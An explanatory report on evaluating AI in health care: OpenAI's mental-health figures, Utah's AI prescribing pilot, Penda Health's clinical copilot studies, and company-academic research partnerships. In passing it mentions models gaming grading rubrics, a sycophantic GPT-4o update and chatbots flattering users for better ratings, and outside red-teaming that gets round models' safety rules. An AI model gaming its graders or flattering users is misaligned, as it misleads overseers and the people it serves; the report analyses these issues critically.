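| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

Only the first column shows clinicians' judgments, which cover just over 1,800 answers. It compares the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than the version of GPT-5 that the October update replaced, so it can't separate the update's effect from the improvement GPT-5 had already brought. The announcement also gives the fall in undesired answers but not the share that remained, and it doesn't describe any step to keep clinicians from knowing which model wrote each answer.

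The other two columns compare the two versions of GPT-5, but they measure compliance with OpenAI's own definitions, which the company used both to train the model and to grade it. Clinicians had reviewed the definitions, so they are not arbitrary. But a model can learn to satisfy a written guide in ways its writers would not endorse, as the medical model that Scale AI trained on rubrics did.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. Their disagreement should affect the old and new models alike, so it is no reason to dismiss the falls of 39% to 52%. But it makes the verdict on any single answer less reliable, including the verdicts that later became standards for automatic grading.

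The live estimates are difficult to make because the events are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. The company has to find such conversations with automatic detection, which also flags harmless ones. For its other tests, it chose conversations likely to provoke bad answers. The 92% in the table is therefore a score on hard cases, and OpenAI states that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use.

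OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models, and warned that later figures might not be comparable as its definitions change. It did not publish the data behind its broader comparison with physicians in June 2026, so outsiders can't use that comparison to check whether the October gains have lasted.

### Loosening review in stages

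OpenAI's clinicians judged answers from outside the live service. In a pilot that Utah approved in October 2026, doctors review an AI's decisions as part of the service, with lighter review as cases accumulate. The AI, from Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

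| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

If there are no serious mistakes among 100 patients, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of such mistakes at about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. For a skin cream, a late correction may do little harm, because the doctor can call the patient and change the treatment. The same limits would be far too high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The short list therefore contributes as much to safety as the review does.

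The early stages depend on physicians catching the AI's errors, but physicians see the AI's choice before they approve each prescription. If they chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, the company would have independent judgments to use in the later stages.

The weekly sample has to detect when the AI gets worse, for example after the company updates its model. If the AI began to make a serious mistake for one patient in 100, a weekly sample of 20 would include at least one such case in only 18% of weeks. The chance of including at least one over ten weeks would be 87%. A company that uses small samples should therefore go back to reviewing every case whenever the model or its instructions change.

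The pilot is too new to show whether the AI prescribes well. Unlike the randomised trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, it also has no comparison group.

### Running the loop alongside patient care

The clinic can record most of what it needs without a form, because the software already tracks whether a nurse sent, edited or discarded a draft. The software should immediately ask only what information the draft lacked, because Airbnb's staff were less consistent about this later. Judgements of quality can wait for the scheduled review.

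If the clinic hires outside reviewers, it should pay by the hour and base the time allowed on how long its own doctors take. At three minutes a draft, 200 reviews cost $1,000 to $1,500 at the rates lawyers received in *JudgmentBench*. A reviewer who finishes in a fifth of the usual time may have skimmed the drafts or used a chatbot, and the clinic can ask them to explain a few verdicts by phone.

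The rules for releasing a new version should be written before anybody sees its test results. The new version needs to score no worse than the old one on several measures, chosen so that no single shortcut can improve them all, such as the pass rate, the share of messages answered without a handover, and the accuracy of any medical fact it states. One named doctor should be able to stop a release on an impression alone. The stop lasts until somebody has written test messages for the suspected fault and run both versions on them.

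Some replies, such as confirmations of an appointment, may eventually go out without a nurse reading them first. The clinic can copy Utah's order for each type of message:

1. A nurse reads every reply before it goes out, until 300 in a row contain no serious error. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults, the 95% limit on the error rate is then about 1.25%, not 1%.
2. Replies go out at once, and a nurse reads all of them the same day.
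3. A nurse reads a random sample each week, large enough to detect the error rate that the clinic has decided it can't accept.

A type of message goes back to the first stage after one serious error, a new model or a change to the instructions. Messages about symptoms should stay at the first stage.

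## One system through an audit, a company study and a university trial

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Since February 2024, the officers have had AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reads their notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. Penda first did its own audit of the tool, then studied it with OpenAI, which supplies the model, and finally took part in a randomised trial with Kenyan and British researchers.

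### The first version and its audit

In the first version, the officer clicked a button to get comments from the model. Soon after the launch, Penda's quality team picked 100 cases at random and scored the comments from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, while one record contained too little to judge. The team found no harmful advice.

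By the rule of three, finding no harmful advice in 99 cases put the upper limit on its rate at about 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review of the same version, in which 30 Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 uses of the tool between July and September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. If that was the true rate during the audit, a sample of 99 cases had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice.

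The difference probably comes from the questions and the reviewers. Penda's team gave each response a single score, so one bad sentence in a good answer might not have lowered it much. The physicians answered a separate question about harm, with a list of problems to look for, such as wrong doses and missed diagnoses. The physicians may also have been too strict. One of them accounted for 10 of the 37 responses with major safety concerns, and a later check found that many of the 37 were judgement calls. In most of them, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes.

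Officers at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). They reduced or removed a risk in their own notes after only 22% of the helpful warnings. Some of that gap may not be real, because an officer who leaves a mistake unchanged after the model's output supports it appears to have adopted the advice.

Korom and colleagues put the first version's uptake at about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Penda's logs, use rose slowly from 4% of visits in February 2024 to 47% in September. In interviews, officers said they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, and complained that it suggested drugs not sold in Kenya and tests their clinics rarely did. Yet 99.5% of the ratings officers gave the model's responses were a thumbs up, so a clinic that relied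 on those ratings would have seen almost no sign of the harmful advice.

### What officers' feedback changed

In the second version, introduced in January 2025, the model checks the notes automatically and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Penda changed the design repeatedly after testing it with officers.

It first planned to run the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often told the patient what would happen next and was reluctant to change it. The model now runs whenever the officer finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. Testing also revealed a loop in which dismissing a red alert set off another check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert.

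Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs still raise a red alert. Penda set the alert levels by writing definitions and examples into the prompt, without training the model. After the launch, officers reported alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take (OpenAI, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025).

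The first design showed only red pop-up alerts. Penda added a yellow bell, which officers can ignore, for less serious problems. It also added a green tick, because officers otherwise waited in case an alert was coming. Officers must still acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

Some problems appeared only in real use. When Penda's staff watched officers at work in every clinic, they found the tool had slowed because so many requests arrived at once. Engineers rewrote the code, and responses then took less than three seconds on average.

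### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, in which the model checked their notes and logged alerts that the officers did not see. Penda could then compare the alerts that officers saw with those their colleagues would have seen during the same weeks.

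Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of any part of the notes was red. If an officer corrects the problem, the check runs again and usually turns yellow or green. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the visible alerts were making little difference. Penda judged the alerts generally sound and began coaching the officers who had the tool. Respected colleagues explained its value, managers discussed real cases, and each officer received their own rate and ranking among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the coached group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

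A falling rate can mean better care or notes written to satisfy the model. To check whether the alerts meant anything, Korom and colleagues compared them with physicians' ratings of the same visits:

| Model's last signal | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The signals on diagnosis and treatment were informative, but those on the choice of tests were not. Physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that received a green signal.

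Shadow mode creates an ethical problem because the system may detect a danger without alerting anyone. Penda received five safety reports about patients in the shadow group. In three of them, showing the hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse, and one of those three patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. An infant with low oxygen also died in the group with visible alerts, after several red alerts that the officer may not have seen.

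### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Penda and OpenAI analysed the rollout together. They reported a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 of these visits. The physicians saw the notes without names and knew nothing about the tool or the purpose of the study. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

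To train the raters, three physicians on the research team agreed on an example for every score on every scale. A rater unsure whether a treatment plan deserved a 2 or a 3 could compare it with the example of each. The raters also trained by video call and had regular sessions for questions.

Two physicians independently rated about a quarter of the visits. Their scores were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, compared with 52% expected from random scores on a five-point scale. On whether a visit contained an error, Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can be used when different raters judge different cases, was only 0.22 to 0.29. The raters still disagreed a lot after training. But because they did not know which officers had the tool, random disagreement should have made a real difference harder to see, not created a false one.

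During the seven weeks with coaching, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study's figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. Only officers with the tool were coached, so the study measured the combined effect of the alerts and the managers' attention. These officers also had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and wrote longer notes. A physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether an officer failed to ask a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer.

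OpenAI's models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and by 19% in o3's. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because the officers wrote their notes with feedback from a language model, and another language model then graded them. A study that used only model judges might have overstated the benefit.

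Patients reported no clear difference. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

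### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

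Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know which officers had it, then judged each reported event. If they could not agree, a third member decided.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a slight harm.

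The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions probably because the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
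|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted analysis is fairer because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic, but it depends on a statistical model with only 196 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they provide less support than 14 independent estimates would, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

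News reports could give readers opposite impressions of the same result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, an adjusted figure that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw failure rates, which were higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%).

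The comparison may also understate the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably just spent 11 weeks using it. If they had learned from its alerts, the two groups would have been more alike.

The physicians' panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with fever received the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started treatment.

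The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (72%). In at least 521 of these, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all, since officers followed it fully in only 195 cases overall.

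The 72% suggests that officers ignored a lot of good advice, though some may have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who refused a test. A better model would have done little for these patients unless officers acted on its alerts.

### Who ran each study

| | Audit, 2024 | Study with OpenAI, 2025 | Trial, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Internal to Penda | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
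| Design | Penda | Penda and OpenAI | Researchers in Kenya and Britain, with Penda staff |
| Ratings | Penda's quality team | 108 physicians selected by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians |
| Analysis | Penda | Penda and OpenAI | Statisticians in Kenya and at Birmingham |
| Main measure | Quality of the AI's comments | Errors in officers' notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The trial was more independent than the earlier studies, but not completely. Two of Penda's leaders helped design it and hold stock options in the company. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no part in the trial. The trial's senior author, Bilal Mateen, works for PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, and told Michigan Public that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The main protection against bias was that the people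 who collected and judged patients' outcomes did not know which officers had the tool.

The independent panel's ratings support the company's finding that notes improve with the tool. In both studies, any short-term benefit to patients was too small or too uncertain to detect. The main results differ mostly because OpenAI and Penda chose errors in the notes as their main measure, while the trial's researchers chose treatment failure.

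### What better ratings say about patients' health

Expert ratings can show whether an officer recorded the right facts, made a reasonable diagnosis and chose a suitable treatment. They are good at exposing mistakes visible in the notes, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. They can't show whether the notes describe the patient accurately or whether the treatment helped.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these gaps at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians rated some of the plans from the written records alone.

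For the 59 patients whom both groups assessed, the academic physicians found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Among all 450 patients whose plans the clinic physicians rated, the drop was 1 point. The revised plans also did no better when checked against laboratory tests. After the model's feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not find significantly more cases.

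The academic physicians may have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues note that more highly trained reviewers may know more about its long-term risks. The clinic physicians may instead have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment. The 59 patients were also unusual, selected because the first plan looked harmful or because the rating had changed a lot. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a better rating from someone reading the notes always means the patient got better care.

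A real improvement in care may not show up in patients' health within two weeks. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have a cold or another illness that passes without treatment. For someone with high blood pressure, the benefit of a correct diagnosis may be avoiding a stroke ten years later. The trial's null result therefore leaves open whether the better notes will eventually benefit patients.

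### How large a trial would have to be

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. The adjusted odds ratio suggests a smaller drop, roughly from 2.0% to 1.55%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 27,000 patients, assuming their results were independent.

Patients of the same officer are not fully independent, because a careful officer's patients all tend to do a little better. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

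design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and r measures how much more similar results are among one officer's patients than among patients in general. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an r of about 0.0056. Under those assumptions, the trial would need about 40,000 patients and 440 officers, before allowing for dropouts. Mateen gave Michigan Public a much higher figure, about 139,000 people, for detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures, but the article doesn't include the assumptions behind it.

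Penda has only a little over 100 officers. If r is 0.0056, 100 officers can't provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would, however many patients each one sees. A decisive trial would therefore need several clinic networks.

Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer. The trial recorded 14 patients with such an event in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. A smaller trial could follow patients whose treatment has a measurable result, for instance by checking the blood pressure of people with hypertension six months later.

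### Shadow mode and a fair test in a clinic

A clinic that plans to use AI-drafted replies can begin with a month in shadow mode. The model drafts a reply to every message, but staff answer without seeing it. Experts then rate 200 pairs of replies without knowing which came from the model. The staff's replies can later serve as reference answers that no AI suggestion has influenced. One clinician should read, on the same day, any draft that mentions an emergency, so that no warning goes unseen.

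If the tool raises alerts, the clinic should have experts rate a sample of messages in each alert category before it coaches staff to clear the alerts. It should fix or switch off alerts that don't predict errors, like Penda's alerts about tests, so that staff don't spend time just clearing them.

Next, the software can randomly decide for each patient whether staff see the drafts. The clinic should choose one main outcome in advance, such as whether the patient has to contact it again about the same problem within 14 days. If 10% of patients normally do so, detecting a drop to 9% would require about 27,000 patients, which would take at least three months at 10,000 messages a month. A small practice can't run a test that large alone, but it can agree on the same outcome with other practices and pool the results.

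## How companies and academic researchers work together

A foundation funded the Kenyan trial of Penda's tool, and outside statisticians analysed the results. Few partnerships between companies and academics give outsiders that much control. Readers can judge how far to trust a joint study by asking who chose the question, who held the data, who paid and who could publish.

Four well-documented arrangements show how such work can differ. Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics to study its sites during the 2020 US election. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a university research laboratory, studied people's emotional use of ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had mathematicians write a test called FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives academics grants for research on AI safety.

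| | Meta election project | OpenAI and MIT | FrontierMath | UK grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Meta and the academics | OpenAI and MIT | Epoch AI | Researchers, within the institute's priorities |
| Who held the data | Meta and a survey organisation | OpenAI, which passed cleaned trial data to MIT | OpenAI and Epoch AI, except for the answers to 50 problems | The funded researchers |
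| Who paid | Meta covered participants' costs; academics took no company money | The trial paper's acknowledgements name no funder | OpenAI | The UK government, with companies and other governments |
| Who could publish | The academics, without Meta's approval | Both, jointly | Epoch AI could publish scores but not the problems | Depends on the grant agreement |

These are case reports, mostly written by the partners, so they cannot show how often such arrangements succeed. Researchers rarely publish papers about collaborations that end because a company withdraws its data or an academic leaves.

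### Meta's election project

Facebook (2020) announced the project in August 2020, before the election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. The journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported that the academics took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish. Tucker said refusing money was crucial to the team's independence.

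Companies and academics designed the studies together, but the lead academics had the final say on the registered analysis plan, a dated document that fixes the measures and comparisons before anyone sees the results. The plan prevents a company from later dropping a measure with unwelcome results and academics from searching the data for a dramatic one.

A third organisation, NORC, dealt with the participants. Its *2020 Election Research Project* describes six rounds of surveys of Facebook and Instagram users and five with each of two other samples. NORC also asked participants for consent to collect their Facebook and Instagram records and to track their use of apps and websites.

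The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, almost three years after the announcement. Some experiments changed what people saw in their feeds during the campaign. These changes did not reduce political polarisation, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics.

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who published his assessment in *Science*. He told Tech Policy Press that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had decided to let them in and, according to Tech Policy Press, was closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and workflow.

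Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show only small effects and pushed to finish them first, Wagner says in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. The first news from the project was therefore that changing the feeds did little. The order of publication did not change the papers' results, but it could influence the debate about whether to regulate Meta.

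Meta responds in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence throughout and did not answer to the company. Both accounts can be right, because Meta was describing the academics' freedom within the studies they ran, while Wagner objected mainly to Meta's influence over which studies they ran and when.

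According to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), some academics who took part in the Facebook election project praised the access but warned against using the same model again. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a commentary from a university research centre, argues that researchers should have regular access to platform data without having to negotiate an invitation. It adds that a well-connected American team cannot provide all the scrutiny these companies need.

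*What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarises a critique by Munger, who regards the partnership's research as the best work of its kind but argues that social media sites change too fast for anyone to repeat the experiments. The precise results describe a version of Facebook that no longer exists. A legal right to data would not solve this problem, which is at least as serious for AI systems, because their developers may replace a model several times in a year.

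### OpenAI and MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab divided their project into two studies. In one, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff analysed real conversations. To protect users' privacy, no person read them. A language model labelled each one for signs such as a user seeking support or calling ChatGPT a friend, and OpenAI stored only the labels. OpenAI also surveyed just over 4,000 users.

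The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. Phang and colleagues give the figure as about 36 million automatic classifications of just over 3 million conversations, so someone who reads only the announcement could overestimate the amount of data more than tenfold.

The MIT team carried out the second study, a randomised trial. OpenAI's researchers thought people should agree in advance to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so the partners recruited volunteers instead of changing the service for ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral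 voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The partners obtained ethics approval together and registered their questions and hypotheses. OpenAI removed personal details from the messages and recordings before passing them to MIT.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished under the study's rules, which excluded anyone who missed three days in a row within a week. The results therefore describe people willing to keep up a daily task for a month.

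OpenAI put its name to findings unfavorable to its product, which is some evidence that the partnership did not suppress bad results. OpenAI published the instructions for its automatic classifiers, so anyone can run them on other conversations. But nobody outside the company can rerun the main analysis, because the conversations are private and the study did not keep their text.

The study also shows that publishing a warning about a risk does not guarantee that a company will prevent it. Phang and colleagues mention the risk that a chatbot will use flattery and similar social cues to win better ratings. Five weeks after the study was announced, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model used in the trial. OpenAI did not promise to test new models routinely for emotional reliance until October, and it is unclear from its account whether the work with MIT prompted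 the change.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems written by experts. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, o3 scored slightly above 25% on the test, while earlier models scored below 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the LessWrong forum that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

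*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch AI, describes its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 math problems, and it can see all of them and every solution except 50 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them never learned this.

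*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch AI's reply to the complaint, which said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company can gain from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of its model that scores best. The 50 hidden solutions were the main protection, and Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published its clarification. With 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The hidden set could therefore reveal a score that came mostly from memorised answers, but not a modest advantage.

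The mathematicians had a separate complaint, because someone willing to help write a public test may not want to do the same work for one company. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors, before they start, who is paying and who can see their work.

### Public money for evaluation and oversight

Public grants give researchers a source of funding other than companies. The UK AI Security Institute says its £5 million Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profit organisations between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. The fund's subjects include how people can keep control of systems that act on their own, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

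The institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on keeping advanced AI systems safe. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that it had awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries by March 2026. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to a fifth of that round, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Because the money is pooled, an academic who criticises one company's model does not have to ask that company for the next grant, but the fund still depends partly on companies that can stop contributing.

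Grants can also be irregular. Cummings expected a second round in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications have closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although other academic grants will follow.

*The Alignment Project*, the government's notice to applicants, offers money, computing power and possible private investment, but not access to companies' users or records. Such a grant could pay for an experiment on how well doctors catch errors made by a model that anyone can download, but it could not, by itself, show whether people who use ChatGPT are becoming dependent on it.

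### Access, money and time

Academics without a partnership can study whatever is public. The Stanford team that audited MedCalc-Bench could check every reference answer because the test was public. Companies' own systems are harder to study. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared the access that seven developers gave outside safety researchers. Anthropic had given one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their leading models.

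When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can rerun exactly the same model years later, and the company can't cut off their access by suspending an account. But companies often keep the weights of the most widely used systems private, so academics may have to choose between a model they can examine closely and one that more people use.

Academics who refuse a company's money can still depend on companies for computing power. In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. She argues that academics who rely on companies for computing power end up asking different questions. This is hard to prove because nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to propose.

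### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers can also test a commercial system without asking its owner, but this can break the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the testing that reveals serious flaws, such as attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They also reported that researchers working in the public interest had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator copied existing work.

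These accounts come from informal discussions among researchers who chose to do such work. The discussions did not include people who gave up because they feared a lawsuit, so the accounts can't show how much research the terms have prevented.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make researchers two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, and it lifts any terms that would forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it agrees to try not to suspend their accounts and to restore any account it suspends by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of good faith. A university could decide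 who qualifies, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data.

Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft, although Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

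In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) lists the commitments:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised;
- take no legal action against it;
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
- support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim.

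The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A clinic that adopted it could protect people who test its own message service, but could not waive the model supplier's terms.

US law gives researchers less certainty about which testing methods are legal. In 2024, the Library of Congress concluded that some methods, such as writing prompts that trick a model or getting round usage limits, do not break the main US law against bypassing digital locks. But it refused to create an exemption for AI researchers, and other methods may still be illegal, according to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to get companies to offer similar protection for research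 on AI flaws, including safety problems that are not security holes.

Researchers also lack a common way to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues describe people who told only close contacts about a flaw because they did not know what they could safely publish. A prompt that gets past one company's safety rules may work on another's, so a private report to one developer can leave the others exposed. Some of the same researchers later proposed a standard report form and a central service that would pass each report to every developer affected. HackerOne's promise does not provide for this kind of sharing, since each organisation that adopts it deals only with its own systems.

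### Academic partners and paid auditors

Several rules and promises from 2026 call for outside auditors, whose job differs from that of academic partners. An auditor checks whether a company has met a standard, and the company usually pays for the audit, while an academic can ask whether the standard is any good and normally expects to publish the answer. For example, an auditor could have confirmed in April 2025 that GPT-4o had passed all of OpenAI's fixed tests, but it would have been more useful to find that none of them measured sycophancy.

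Auditors have better access than academics, because a contract can let them see records that a company would never give to a university. Both have reasons to please the company, since an auditor wants the contract renewed and an academic wants to keep access to the data. Academics also want something striking to publish.

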